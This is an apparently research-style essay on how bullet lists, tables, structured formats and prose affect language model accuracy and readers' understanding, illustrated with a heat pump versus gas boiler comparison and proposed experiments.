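OpenAI sets out its intentions in a document called the Model Spec. *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) explains that the document covers default style, among much else, in both ChatGPT and the API. OpenAI's announcement of an earlier version summarised the style guidance as aiming for clarity and usability, whether in "neat bullet points, concise code snippets, or a voice conversation". That summary presents bullets as one ordinary option and doesn't mention comparisons.

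### Lists written as sentences

A model told not to use bullets can still write a list. Breunig complains that Fable 5 and Opus 5 "write in bulleted lists while actively avoiding bullets", squeezing short, curt points into dense paragraphs. He partly blames the system prompt, which discouraged bullets without giving a reason. This is one writer's impression, and he didn't compare the same model with and without the rule. But his account is plausible, because a model can follow a rule against bullets by removing the marks and joining the entries into a paragraph.

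For the heating question, the result might read:

> A heat pump costs less to run, although it costs more to install. It is also more efficient, and it produces about 85% less carbon. Good insulation is recommended.

This paragraph would pass Freeburg's test with a score of zero. In a program that counted connecting words, "although" and "also" would count in its favor. But it still gives the running cost without its condition, as the bullets did. Its sentences could also go in almost any order, whereas order usually matters in connected prose. For example, "if better insulation gets it to four, the heat pump becomes cheaper to run" makes sense only after the reader knows what the "four" measures.

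Anthropic seems to have responded to complaints about this style in its November prompt for Opus 5, which calls for "short, direct sentences over compressed or clever phrasing". That may make the paragraphs easier to read, but they won't necessarily include the missing reasons.

Users might get better answers by asking for the reasoning than by banning bullets. Gao and colleagues list 66 features, some of which concern how points relate. Their prompts require an explanation of causes and effects 327 times and "if–then" branches 44 times. The headline scores combine these requirements with others about bullets, titles and sign-offs, so they don't show how often models explained how points relate when asked.

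Freeburg's counts cover only formatting and dashes, so they can't show whether prose restores the reasoning either. A direct test could use the API, where Anthropic's standing instructions don't apply. Researchers would ask one model the same comparison questions in three ways: with no instruction, with a ban on lists and tables, and with a request to explain how the differences affect one another. People who know the subject would then check whether each answer includes the conditions and consequences that matter to the choice and gets them right.

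If banning lists were enough to produce more correct explanations, the list format would have been preventing some of them. If only asking for an explanation had that effect, there would be little reason to blame the bullets. The researchers would also need to compare answers of similar length, since a longer answer has more room for reasons in any format.

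## Whether the required format changes the quality of the answer

Most research on format and quality has tested whether models make more mistakes when told to use a set format, not when told to avoid lists. Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, reported that models did worse on reasoning problems when they had to use formats such as JSON, but sometimes did better at sorting things into categories. JSON is a format for software that gives each piece of information a named field, so a JSON answer has something in common with an attribute list. For example, "Running cost: lower" would become "running_cost": "lower".

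Part of the loss occurred because, on one task, GPT-3.5 Turbo always filled in the answer field before the reasoning field, so it committed to an answer before working anything out. Later studies put the reasoning first and still found losses in some models.

### How much accuracy models lose

*The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) measured the loss in ten models. The paper defines the format tax as a model's score when it answers freely minus its score when it has to use a given format, so a model that falls from 60% to 55% has a format tax of 5 points. The formats tested were JSON, Markdown, XML (which puts named tags around each piece of text) and LaTeX (a typesetting language common in mathematics). The models were tested on 500 competition maths problems, 198 graduate-level science questions and 500 logic puzzles, all of which have right answers, and on 500 writing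 tasks.

The six open-weight models gave free and formatted answers in 144 combinations of model, reasoning test and format, with and without software that enforced the format. Formatting lowered accuracy by a statistically significant amount in 72 combinations and raised it in 4. Losses were most common in maths (40 of 48 combinations) and rare in science.

Markdown is the closest of the four formats to a chatbot's usual layout. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when the prompt asked for Markdown, no software enforced it, and hidden reasoning was off.

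| Model | Science | Maths | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | −3.7 | −4.2 | −5.8 |
| Qwen3-8B | −4.0 | −4.3 | −7.4 |
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −0.2 | −4.3 | +0.9 |
| OLMo 3 7B | −0.3 | −2.0 | +1.8 |
| SmolLM3-3B | +2.9 | −1.4 | −6.0 |
| Nemotron 3 Nano | −5.9 | −1.7 | −6.7 |
| GPT-5-nano | −2.5 | +0.3 | −14.7 |
| GPT-5.4-nano | −1.7 | −0.6 | +7.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.0 | +0.9 | −0.3 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | −0.3 | +3.5 | +11.9 |

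The average accuracy of the first six models in the table, all open-weight, fell from 61.5% with free answers to 58.6% with Markdown and 56.4% with JSON. The last three models, all recent commercial ones, lost little or nothing. Qwen3-32B lost between 3.7 and 5.8 points on every test, while Claude Haiku 4.5 always changed by less than one point.

The Markdown format in this test required one heading for the model's reasoning and another for its answer, with ordinary text under each. It had no bullets or tables, so the model could have written connected prose throughout. The open-weight models followed the format in only 46.5% of their answers. Enforcing the format raised compliance to 94.3%, but accuracy barely changed, at 57.1%. The headings themselves therefore don't seem to have been the main problem.

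### Separating the prompt from the decoder

A required format can interfere with an answer in two ways. The instruction gives the model an extra task, and the decoder, the software that picks each token, may rule out any token that would break the format, which is called constrained decoding. Suppose a model gives "Let" a 70% probability of coming next and a quotation mark 30%, but the format allows only the quotation mark. The decoder will pick the quotation mark every time, and the model then has to continue from an opening it would usually not have produced.

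Many researchers had blamed constrained decoding for the lost accuracy and tried to improve it. To find out how much it contributes, Lee and colleagues compared three kinds of answer:

1. The model answers freely.
2. The prompt asks for a format, but the software doesn't enforce it.
3. The prompt is the same as in the second case, and the software enforces the format.

The difference between the first two is the effect of the prompt, and the difference between the last two is the effect of the decoder. On average, the prompt lowered the open-weight models' scores by 3.9 points, and the decoder lowered them by another 1.6. The prompt or the decoder caused a significant loss or gain in 39 combinations, and in 36 of those the effect was already there with the prompt alone. Only the prompt's effect could apply to a chatbot's bullets, because chat software doesn't normally force a model to write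 Markdown.

The format instruction may make answers worse by changing how much the model writes. Formatted answers were shorter than free ones 71% of the time, and the median difference was 162 tokens. A correct free answer was most likely to become wrong when the formatted version was much shorter or much longer. A shorter answer leaves less room for reasoning, so the harm could come from the length rather than the layout. But hard questions could cause both the large changes in length and the mistakes.

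When the prompt asked for a format, about 24% of the answers that had been correct without one became wrong, or roughly 15 of every 100 questions. Average accuracy fell by only about 4 points, so around 11 of every 100 questions must have changed from wrong to right. Many of the changes from right to wrong were probably due to chance, because the models answered each question only once in each condition, with a setting that allowed a lot of random variation.

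### The effect on writing

The writing test is more relevant to comparison answers because GPT-5.2 judged the quality of the whole text, but the test covered only LaTeX. The table shows results for four of the models. In the two-pass method, the model first writes freely, then converts the text to LaTeX in response to a second request.

| Model | Hidden reasoning | Free score | LaTeX in one pass | LaTeX in a second pass |
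|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | Off | 56.7 | −6.8 | −0.5 |
| Qwen3-32B | On | 56.6 | −8.4 | −2.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | Off | 51.5 | −13.7 | −6.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | On | 54.2 | −11.9 | −4.1 |
| SmolLM3-3B | Off | 32.4 | −6.8 | −4.2 |
| SmolLM3-3B | On | 35.6 | −6.5 | −12.9 |
| GPT-5-nano | Off | 61.7 | −4.8 | −1.5 |
| GPT-5-nano | On | 71.1 | −7.9 | −1.1 |

When Lee and colleagues removed the LaTeX code and had GPT-5.2 judge the remaining prose, the scores hardly changed on average. The lower scores therefore seem to reflect worse writing rather than the look of the code.

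With hidden reasoning off, the second pass recovered most of the loss for Qwen3-32B and GPT-5-nano, about half for Qwen3-8B, and less for SmolLM3-3B. Hidden reasoning followed by a single pass did not close the gap between free and formatted answers, and it widened the gap for two of the models. GPT-5-nano's LaTeX answers improved from 56.9 to 63.2 with hidden reasoning, but its free answers improved more.

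On the reasoning tests, hidden reasoning nearly eliminated the drop in performance caused by the required format. One likely explanation is that a model can solve a maths problem in its hidden reasoning and then only has to copy out the result. In a writing task, the quality of the answer depends on the visible text itself. A comparison combines both kinds of task, because the model can work out in advance that gas is cheaper, but the user still needs to see why.

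The model also had to write a complete LaTeX document with setup commands and special codes, which is much more work than writing bullets. These figures therefore probably overstate how much a Markdown list would reduce the quality of an answer.

### Why two studies disagree about Claude Haiku

Fan (2026) argues in *Capacity, Not Format* that a required format does harm only when the problem already uses most of the model's capacity. On easy school maths, none of the four models in the study lost significant accuracy. The next test used 100 problems from the hardest level of a competition maths collection.

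| Model | Asked to think step by step | Detailed prose prompt | JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not given | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

JSON made no real difference to Sonnet's score but lowered Haiku's by 36 points. The JSON instructions also required a lot of extra material, such as a restatement of the problem, possible pitfalls and a second way of checking the answer, and the detailed prose prompt required the same material without JSON. Haiku lost 8 points with the prose prompt and a further 28 with JSON, so the extra material alone can't explain the loss.

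However, the prose in this comparison would look more like an attribute list with long entries than connected prose, because the prompt asked for seven labelled sections, including "Known Values" and "Verification". The 8 points that Haiku lost are therefore closer than the 36 points to the loss caused by labelling an answer, although they also include the effect of the extra work.

Lee and colleagues found no such problem with Haiku, whose accuracy on maths rose by 1.1 points when they asked for JSON without enforcing it. The two studies differ in three ways that could explain their different results.

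The problems in Fan's study were harder because they all came from the top difficulty level. But Haiku solved 88.7% of them without a required format, compared with 91.8% in the other study, so difficulty alone can't explain much.

The two studies also used very different templates. Lee and colleagues used simple ones built around the model's reasoning and its answer. Fan's main template had more than twenty fields, and the model had to fill in seven of them again for every step of the solution. The two studies agree when the templates are similar. With just one reasoning field and one answer field in Fan's template, Haiku scored 90.3%, compared with 86.0% for free answers in the same set of runs.

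Finally, Fan cut answers off at 2,048 tokens, whereas the limit in the other study was 8,192. Haiku ran out of space in 49% of its long JSON answers, and nearly all of those were wrong. Raising the limit recovered most of the loss:

| Limit on answer length | Answers cut off | Haiku's accuracy with long JSON |
|---|---|---|
| 2,048 tokens | 49% | 52.5% |
| 4,096 tokens | 9% | 81.7% |
| 8,192 tokens | 2% | 84.0% |

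Most of Haiku's 36-point loss therefore came from combining a long form with a short token limit. That has little bearing on a five-entry list about heating, which is far shorter than 2,048 tokens.

Running out of space doesn't fully explain the drop in accuracy. GPT-4o-mini never reached the limit and still lost 28 points, and quadrupling the limit raised its accuracy only from 34% to 36%. Fan thinks weaker models have trouble reasoning while keeping track of brackets, field names and the order of the fields. Markdown bullets require much less of this tracking.

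Sonnet's apparent immunity to the format is also uncertain. When Fan later repeated the test with the long template, Sonnet scored 60% and 63%, down from 93%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed about the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in the service that runs the model. That's possible, but because only the scores for the longest format fell, it's hard to rule out an effect of the format itself.

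The larger Claude Opus 4.7 scored 96.2% on 133 harder competition problems when answering freely and 91.0% when using JSON. It solved ten problems only when answering freely and three only when using JSON, a difference that could be due to chance.

One of Fan's results separates the effect of layout from the effect of terseness better than the others. GPT-4o scored 58.7% with the JSON template that included a reasoning field, but 17.0% with a JSON template that held only the answer. Since both templates were JSON, most of the difference must come from leaving out the reasoning. Haiku scored about the same with either template, so not every model is this sensitive.

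### Reasoning first and formatting later

If models have trouble reasoning and filling in a form at the same time, they should do better when they finish reasoning first. Fan tested this with a prompt that told the model to solve the problem in ordinary language, then put its solution into JSON. Haiku's accuracy rose from 54.3% to 82.0%, and GPT-4o-mini's rose from 37.4% to 56.7%. With no required format, they scored 89.0% and 59.6% in the same experiment.

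But the delayed prompt also used a much shorter template than the one that had caused the trouble. In a separate set of runs, Haiku scored 86.0% with a similarly short template and no delay, so its recovery may have come mostly from the shorter template. GPT-4o-mini provides better evidence that the delay helped, since it scored only 47.1% with the short template and no delay. These runs took place at different times, so the comparison is rough.

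The two-pass method used by Lee and colleagues is a cleaner test because it keeps the same templates and only moves the formatting into a second request. Across 72 combinations of model, test and format, it significantly improved accuracy over one-pass formatting in 42 and reduced it in 2. A single pass with hidden reasoning improved accuracy in 43 and reduced it in 11. Tam and colleagues had also found that most models did about as well as they did with free answers if they wrote in ordinary language first and then converted the result.

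A user could ask a chatbot to explain a comparison first and then convert the explanation into a table. The table would probably keep the verdict but might leave out the conditions attached to it. An accuracy test would not detect that omission, because it checks only the final answer.

### Evidence that the format makes no difference

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, argue that much of the earlier evidence came from poorly matched prompts. They describe how Will Kurt reran the tests from Tam's team with more comparable instructions and found that structured answers did better. In their own experiments, they kept the instructions for free-form and structured answers as similar as possible and asked for reasoning before the answer in both.

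They tested GPT-4o on eight sets of problems in JSON, XML and YAML (another format with named fields) and found no causal effect of the format in 43 of 48 settings. The 48 settings are 24 comparisons, each judged at two thresholds of statistical significance. At the stricter threshold, the format had an effect in two of the 24 comparisons, a loss of 2.7 points in one and a gain of 3.7 in the other. With 24 tests at that threshold, we would expect one or two to show an effect by chance.

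This is good evidence that required formats don't cause a large, general drop in GPT-4o's accuracy, but it doesn't rule out smaller effects. On one set of questions about running computer systems, accuracy was 25% with free answers and 33% with JSON. That eight-point difference was not statistically significant, so the test could also have missed a real loss of the same size. On several other tests, GPT-4o was already right about 95% of the time, which left little room for a format to help.

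The smaller models in the study were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 settings. All three studies found that formats affect some small or weak models more than others. Yuan and colleagues also found that OpenAI's o3, which writes hidden reasoning, was consistently unaffected. Current chatbots often reason before answering, so they are probably closer to o3 than to the small models with hidden reasoning turned off.

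### When structure helps

A set format sometimes improves answers. On the logic puzzles, GPT-5.4-nano and Grok 4.1 Fast did better with nearly every format. For each model, Lee and colleagues read 100 puzzles that it had solved only with a format. Most of the free-form answers had failed through real mistakes in reasoning, and the template seems to have helped the models work through the clues in order.

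In one example, Nemotron 3 Nano often began a logic puzzle by drawing a Markdown table when it was free to choose its format. It filled in the table before working through all the clues, and the early mistakes led to others. When required to answer in JSON, it had to reason in a separate field first, which raised its accuracy by about 8 points.

Tables can also help models use information they already have. *Better Think with Tables* (2024) tested eight models on requests such as finding every Argentine footballer who prefers the left foot. Each model received the same facts either as sentences or as a table. The table improved performance by an average of 5.34 percentage points, or 40.29% in relative terms. The relative figure is high partly because scores on one task, editing certain records, rose from only 8.5% to 20.5%. The average score for finding records rose from 55.5% to 62.1%.

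Some of this gain came from regular wording. In tests on the football data, the score for finding records was 68.3% with natural sentences, 70.6% with sentences that followed one template, and 74.0% with a table. A specification sheet has the same advantage, because each fact is in a predictable place.

The tables in the main experiment were in the prompt, not the answer. But the paper also reports consistent gains when a model first wrote out the facts as a table and then used them to answer a request. Two models with hidden reasoning also did better when prompted to first turn the text into a table in that reasoning. All these tests used models that are now old. *Prompt Design at Scale* (2026), which varied the format of much longer prompts, reports that no format was best throughout. Plain text gave the worst results for a Claude Haiku model at one length and the best for Claude Sonnet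 5 at another.

The effects of answer format are just as mixed in information extraction, where a model picks out facts from a text. In *Lost in Formatting*, Ravikumar, Ibrahim and Batista-Navarro (2026) ran more than 280 experiments with models trained for this task. In some cases, changing only the answer format shifted scores by over 40%, but no format was always best.

These tasks resemble looking up facts for a comparison. None of the experiments required the model to explain how one attribute changed another.

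### Correct entries need correct facts

Some models format lists well but get few of the facts right. *ListQA* (Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran, 2026) tested 34 models on questions that called for factual lists of three to ten items. Some questions also asked for attributes of each item, such as who received an award nomination and whether they won. Without hidden reasoning, the best model scored 36.5% for accuracy. One version of Qwen 3.5 used the correct format in 82.2% of its answers but scored only 18.9% for accuracy.

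Lists with attributes were much harder than simple lists, but mainly because they need more facts. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 43.0% on simple lists and 22.4% on those with attributes. When Kulkarni and Vaideeswaran gave it the Wikipedia page with the answers, its scores rose to 86.0% and 82.8%, so it could organise the facts once it had them.

The study didn't test prose answers on the same facts, so it can't show whether lists make errors more likely. But it suggests that a wrong entry in a chatbot's comparison may come from missing knowledge, in which case a paragraph would contain the same error.

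### From exam answers to comparisons

The free answers in these studies could take any layout, and at least one model, Nemotron, used tables. The format tax is therefore the loss in quality from replacing a model's usual layout with one chosen by someone else. If a chatbot normally answers comparisons with bullets, requiring prose could also lower the quality of its answers.

The scores also leave out most of what makes a comparison useful. In the reasoning tests, a model gets full marks for the right number or letter, however poor its explanation. Yuan and colleagues noted that models can reach correct answers through faulty reasoning, but they scored only the answers and left the reasoning to later work. On such a test, "Best option: gas boiler" would score as well as a paragraph that explained when the heat pump would be the better choice.

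The parts of a maths problem also depend on each other more than the parts of a comparison do. A mistake in the second line of a calculation usually makes the result wrong, but a model can get a heat pump's emissions wrong and still get its installation cost right. An early result from Fan suggests that this dependence matters. On multiple-choice questions, a JSON template that made Haiku analyse each option separately raised its accuracy in law by 15 points and lowered it in physics by 13. Physics questions often need a chain of steps, while looking carefully at each option may help more with law questions. These numbers are rough because the model answered only 100 questions in each subject, once each.

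Comparing heating systems can require two kinds of work. Describing each system separately is like going through the options in a law question, and a labelled form might make a model less likely to leave one out. Working out the running costs takes a chain of steps, like a physics question.

For a strong current model, a few bullets probably reduce accuracy little, if at all. Bullets are simpler than JSON, and many recent models did well even with JSON. Entries too short to hold the reasoning are more likely to cause problems.

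### A test with the same facts

The missing experiment would change only the form of a model's answer. Each question would come with a sheet of all the relevant facts, so that gaps in the model's knowledge couldn't affect the result. For the heating question, the sheet would include energy prices, installation costs, and the heat pump's efficiency before and after the insulation work. Every sheet would contain at least one dependency that could change the verdict.

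Researchers would ask for four kinds of answer, so that they could separate layout from terseness:

| | About 60 words | About 200 words |
|---|---|---|
| **Labelled entries** | Short attribute list | Attribute list with room for reasons |
| **Paragraphs** | Short connected prose | Longer connected prose |

The four prompts would need to be equally detailed, and the verdict would have to come at the same point in every answer. The length limit should be high enough that no answer gets cut off. It would also be worth running the test with hidden reasoning both on and off, and collecting several answers to each question.

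Before seeing any answers, people who know the subject would list the dependencies that matter. Each answer would get one score for the share of these it stated correctly, and another for whether its verdict followed from the facts and from its own reasons. To stop graders from favouring a layout, an assistant could first copy each answer's claims into a plain numbered list, without adding connections the model had left out.

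A second version of each fact sheet would change one fact so that the verdict should flip. For example, the electricity price could rise until gas became cheaper. If a model still recommended the heat pump, it would have missed that the verdict depends on the electricity price. If it switched to gas without mentioning the price, it would have used that dependency without explaining it, which current accuracy tests can't detect.

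About 150 questions would be enough for an 80% chance of detecting a ten-point difference between two of the forms, if the two gave different results on a fifth of the questions.

If paragraphs stated more of the dependencies than labelled entries of the same length, the layout itself would be the problem. If long paragraphs and long entries did equally well and the short versions of both did badly, the problem would be terseness, and a chatbot could keep its bullets if it wrote fuller entries. The researchers could also have the model turn its own long paragraphs into short lists and count how many conditions disappeared, which would show how much of the explanation is lost when a model reasons first and formats later.

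## What readers learn from lists, tables and prose

Even if a model's answer includes all the dependencies, the reader still has to notice, understand and use them. Psychologists were testing how layout affects readers long before chatbots existed. They mostly tested students' memory of texts written by people, but some of those texts compared several things, as an answer about heating systems does.

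### Six wildcats in three layouts

In an experiment that Kauffman and Kiewra published in 2010, college students had 15 minutes to learn 78 facts about six kinds of wildcat. One group studied ordinary text, another studied an outline that listed each cat's attributes under its name, and a third studied a two-way table of the cats and their attributes (Kiewra, *Using Graphic Organizers to Improve Teaching and Learning*).

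The students then took a test of single facts and two tests of relationships. One relationship test covered how the cats compared on a single attribute, such as weight, and the other covered how attributes were related, such as whether heavier cats had larger or smaller ranges. The table group did better than the other two groups on all three tests, though Kiewra doesn't say by how much.

In three experiments published in 1999, college students read or heard a passage about fish or wildcats, then studied the same information as text, an outline or a table. They learned more relationships from the outlines than from the text, and more from the tables than from the outlines. A list such as an outline can therefore help readers learn how facts relate.

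Kiewra explains the table's advantage with an example about the planets. A reader using an outline has to collect a distance and a speed for each of eight planets, from 16 separate places, to discover that planets farther from the sun travel more slowly. In a table, those numbers are in two rows. Outlines and tables both have labels that make single facts easy to find, and both leave out less important words, but only the table puts all the values for one attribute next to each other.

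Readers can still miss a pattern in a table if its rows and columns are in an unhelpful order. Kiewra prints two small tables with the same facts about wildcats. In one, it is obvious that the cats with louder calls weigh more and live longer. In the other, the cats and attributes are in a different order, and the pattern is hard to see.

### What the prose left out

The text version of the wildcat material had 2,000 words, the outline 367 and the table 244. At a typical reading speed of 240 words a minute, a student could read the text almost twice in 15 minutes, the outline about ten times and the table about fifteen times. Some of the table's advantage may therefore come from its brevity, which gave students more time to memorise the facts or look for patterns.

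The text probably wasn't connected prose either. Kiewra's sample paragraph about Mercury is an attribute list written as sentences: "Its orbit speed is 30 miles per second. Its diameter is 3,000 miles." A writer explaining the planets could say that planets farther from the sun travel more slowly, so the reader wouldn't have to look for the pattern. The wildcat text may have been livelier than the Mercury paragraph, but all three versions contained the same information, so the text can't have given many explanations that the table lacked. The experiment is good evidence that a table works better than an attribute list written as sentences, but it hardly tests whether a table works better than an explanation.

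A table of two heating systems also shows less than a table of six wildcats or eight planets, which has enough items to show a trend. If the heat pump costs more to install and produces less carbon, a reader can't conclude that expensive systems are generally cleaner. Insulation also changes the running cost within a single system, and a table with one running cost per system would leave that effect out.

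Essays are a better test of whether students can explain something than recall of a single fact, such as a cat's weight. Robinson and Kiewra found in 1995 that students who had studied graphic displays wrote more integrated essays than those who had studied outlines or only the text. This suggests students can turn what they learn from a table into connected prose.

In *Matrix and Mnemonic Text-Processing Adjuncts*, however, Atkinson, Levin and colleagues (1999) found only limited benefits from tables in three experiments, one with college students and two with fifth graders (about ten years old). Kiewra was one of the researchers, so the finding didn't come from critics of the idea.

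### Aligned tables and separate lists

Chatbots often answer a comparison question with a heading for each option and bullets underneath. Readers may think of this as much the same as a table, but it is closer to the outline in the wildcat experiment. With the invented prices of 24p for electricity and 6p for gas, part of such an answer might look like this:

**Heat pump**
- Cost per unit of heat, house as it stands: 8.0p
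- Cost per unit of heat, after better insulation: 6.0p

**Gas boiler**
- Cost per unit of heat, house as it stands: 6.7p
- Cost per unit of heat, after better insulation: 6.7p

An aligned table puts both options on the same row:

| Cost per unit of heat | Heat pump | Gas boiler |
|---|---|---|
| House as it stands | 8.0p | 6.7p |
| After better insulation | 6.0p | 6.7p |

Both versions contain the same four numbers, but the table makes it easier to see that the cheaper system changes from one row to the next. With so few entries, the lists aren't much harder to use. But if each list had ten entries, the reader would have to remember each value while looking about ten lines further down for its match. A model could also leave an attribute out of one list without the reader noticing, whereas a table would have an empty cell.

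The table shows that the cheaper option depends on insulation only because it has a row for each condition. Kiewra's point about order also applies here. If five other rows separated the two cost rows, readers would be less likely to notice that the cheaper option had changed.

An entry such as "Running cost: lower" is aligned differently because it states the comparison, so the reader doesn't have to find a second value. Without either number, though, they can't tell whether the saving is large enough to matter or check whether it applies to their house.

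Prose can also put the values for an attribute side by side, as in "The heat pump's heat costs 8p a unit, against 6.7p for the boiler." Kiewra's sample paragraphs describe one planet at a time, which spreads the values for each attribute across eight paragraphs. Organising the paragraphs by attribute might remove some of the table's advantage.

Medical researchers have tried tables on people who weren't studying for a test. *Effect of different visual presentations on the comprehension of prognostic information* reviews three studies that compared tables with ordinary text for explaining the likely course of an illness.

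| Subject | Correct with text | Correct with a table |
|---|---|---|
| Prostate cancer | 64% | 61% |
| Breast cancer | 61% | 60% |
| Middle ear infection, with and without antibiotics | 72% | 85% |

Only the difference in the ear infection study was statistically significant. That study explicitly set two courses of action side by side, where one would expect alignment to help. One result out of three could easily have another explanation, such as simpler numbers or easier questions. These figures also measure whether people understood the facts, and someone can understand the odds and still make a choice that doesn't suit them.

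In preference studies, people may prefer "structured" answers to plain ones, but that doesn't show whether they would prefer two separate lists or a table, or which would help them more.

### Bullets against paragraphs

Research on bulleted lists has mostly used lists of points about one subject, so it is less relevant to comparisons than the wildcat experiments are. But it tests ordinary bulleted text, which is closer to what chatbots write.

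Frank Jansen (2014), in *How bulleted lists and enumerations in formatted paragraphs affect recall*, tested health flyers, direct mail letters and recipes in five studies. Each text came in two versions, one with a bulleted list and one with the same points in a paragraph. In three studies, readers remembered the points better when they were bulleted. This benefit was smaller when the points were of different kinds. In two studies, the bullets made readers remember less of the text around the list.

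Both limits could matter for attribute lists. A heating list mixes costs, emissions and building work, so its entries are fairly different. Chatbots also tend to put their recommendation, and sometimes its conditions, in a sentence before or after the list. If bullets draw attention away from that sentence, readers may remember that the heat pump has lower emissions but forget that its running cost depends on the insulation. Jansen tested other kinds of text, so applying the results to comparisons is a guess.

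Seki, in *Using Lists to Improve Text Access*, also found that people remembered lists better when each point was on its own line than when the points ran on continuously. In a second experiment, Seki tracked how people read the two layouts on a computer. They went back to the particular points they wanted when the lines were separate, but reread the points in order when the text was continuous. They also understood the separated list faster.

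### What happens when every sentence has a bullet

Those benefits may depend on the text being a list to begin with. Campbell (1999), in *An investigation into the effect of formatting manipulations on reading*, tested the effect of adding bullets to ordinary explanatory text. The tests were for a BBC call centre, where staff had to find answers in briefing documents while talking to callers. Every version of a document had the same wording, so these tests, unlike the wildcat experiments, separate the effect of layout from that of terseness.

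In one experiment, 24 students read a 1,285-word document about skin disorders that had either ordinary paragraphs, a bullet on every sentence, or a blank line between sentences. They then searched a copy of the document for the answers to 24 questions. Those who had first read ordinary paragraphs found the answers fastest, even when the copy was in another format. This suggests that the paragraphs had helped them take in the document when they first read it.

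Campbell then had 12 other students read the document on a screen while a camera tracked their eyes. Those given ordinary paragraphs read 273 words a minute, and those given a bullet on every sentence read 188, which is 31% slower. The second group's eyes also stopped about 37% more often on each page and rested longer at each stop. The size of the slowdown is uncertain because each group had only six readers, and because Campbell's average times per page, 45 and 90 seconds, imply a larger difference than the reading speeds do.

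In the next experiment, Campbell left the first sentence of each paragraph as ordinary text and bulleted only the sentences below it. These first sentences usually introduced or explained the rest. Another 24 students read documents on subjects such as asthma, homelessness and the financial consequences of divorce, then decided whether particular pages contained the answers to questions.

| Task | Ordinary paragraphs | Introductory sentence, then bullets |
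|---|---|---|
| Reading on screen | 234 words a minute | 238 words a minute |
| Checking a page on screen, after reading the document | 4.2 seconds | 3.4 seconds |
| Checking a page on paper, after reading the document | 4.5 seconds | 3.9 seconds |
| Checking a page on screen, without reading the document first | 5.1 seconds | 5.2 seconds |

When bullets had an introductory sentence, they no longer slowed reading, and they helped students find information in a document they had already read. The differences in the first and last rows are too small to be meaningful. Students who hadn't read the document found answers just as quickly in paragraphs as in bullets. This is relevant to someone skimming a chatbot's answer for the first time, although short labelled entries might be easier to skim than Campbell's bulleted sentences.

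The introductory sentences probably helped, but the slow and fast bullets appeared in different experiments, with different documents and students. In Campbell's last experiment, 18 people read both kinds of bullets and ordinary paragraphs, all at about the same speed. They knew they would later have to find information on a blurred copy of the page, and they read much more slowly than the earlier students. Putting a bullet on every sentence may therefore slow people down when they read for content, but make less difference when they are also trying to remember where everything is.

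Campbell suggests that a bullet on every sentence may make every sentence look equally important. If so, attribute lists have the same problem. The heating list gives insulation the same kind of entry as emissions, even though insulation can change the verdict. A sentence before the list, such as "The insulation and radiators decide which system is cheaper to run", would help the reader see which entries to connect. Campbell's experiments make this worth trying, but they measured reading speed and searching, not whether people understood an argument.

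### Remembering an answer and using it

Most of these tests took the text away and asked people what they remembered. A chatbot user can usually keep the answer on the screen while deciding, so they mainly need to find the right facts and see how they apply, though memory still matters if they talk to an installer a week later. A layout that helps people memorise six wildcats may help less with finding and applying facts.

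Students preparing for a test also have a reason to study every fact, whereas a homeowner may read two entries, see "lower" beside running cost and stop there. In the wildcat experiment, students had 15 minutes to find unstated patterns in the table, far longer than most people spend on a chatbot's answer. The experiment may therefore overestimate how many relationships an ordinary user would discover without help.

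None of these experiments on lists, tables and paragraphs asked people to choose an option and then checked whether it suited their circumstances. Such a test would be hard to run with wildcats, but easy with heating systems, phone contracts or insurance policies.

### Experiments with AI answers

Recent experiments have begun to test how the presentation of AI answers affects understanding. *Reasoning Consensus* (2026) gave 18 graduate students problems, some of them medical, along with reasoning from four language models. Each student saw two questions with the reasoning combined in a graph, two with the results of a vote, and two with the transcript of a debate between the models. The models' majority answer was wrong for half of the questions, so students couldn't rely on it.

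Students scored 82% on comprehension with the graph, 82% with the vote and 79% with the debate. The graph took 0.9 points less effort than the vote on a five-point scale, but it didn't improve understanding. Each format had only 36 trials, so the study would probably have detected only a large difference. It also didn't include an attribute list or a connected explanation of a comparison.

*Neither Replacement nor Panacea* (2026) comes closer to measuring how well people choose. It compared a chatbot with a data dashboard for decisions in industrial work. People reported less mental effort with the chatbot, but this advantage disappeared as the tasks became more complex. Their decisions were more accurate with the chatbot only in the first task, and neither tool was consistently better. Making information easier to get doesn't necessarily improve decisions. But the study compared two different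 tools, so it can't show how decisions would change if the same chatbot wrote tables or paragraphs.

Other studies relied on people's opinions of the format. In *Auto-Slides* (2025), 24 researchers compared AI-made slides with a GPT-4 chat summary of a paper's key points. They rated the slides clearer and more helpful for understanding, and most preferred them overall. These ratings don't show whether the researchers learned more from the slides, and the slides differed from the summary in much more than the arrangement of the text.

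*Plain Language Summarization of Environmental Health Research Using Generative AI* collected comments from young people and adults on AI summaries, including a narrative of about 600 words and a bulleted version of about 300. Readers found the narrative long and dense, and its main messages sometimes hard to pick out. They found the bullets easier to skim and understand, but sometimes oversimplified, fragmented and lacking in explanation.

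Those complaints describe the weaknesses of an attribute list well, but bullets may not have caused them. The bulleted summaries were also half as long, and the prompt specified simpler language.

Asking a model for bullets can affect the length of its answers even when there is a word limit. *Evaluation of Large Language Models in Tailoring Educational Content for Cancer Survivors* compared two prompts, one for ordinary text and one for bullets, with 180 answers to each. The models kept to the word limit in 85% of the bulleted answers but only 63.3% of the ordinary-text answers. Overall quality scores were about the same. An experiment on readers would therefore need to check the actual length of the answers, even if both formats had the same limit.

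None of these studies presented the same AI-written comparison as an attribute list and as connected prose, then measured what readers understood or how well they chose. A useful test would compare an aligned table, separate lists and connected prose, and would keep the answer visible to readers throughout.

Such an experiment would need far more people than the 18 and 24 who took part in *Reasoning Consensus* and *Auto-Slides*. If each person answered one question, it would need about 160 people per format for an 80% chance of detecting a difference as large as the one in the ear infection study, and about 1,250 to detect an improvement from 70% to 75%.
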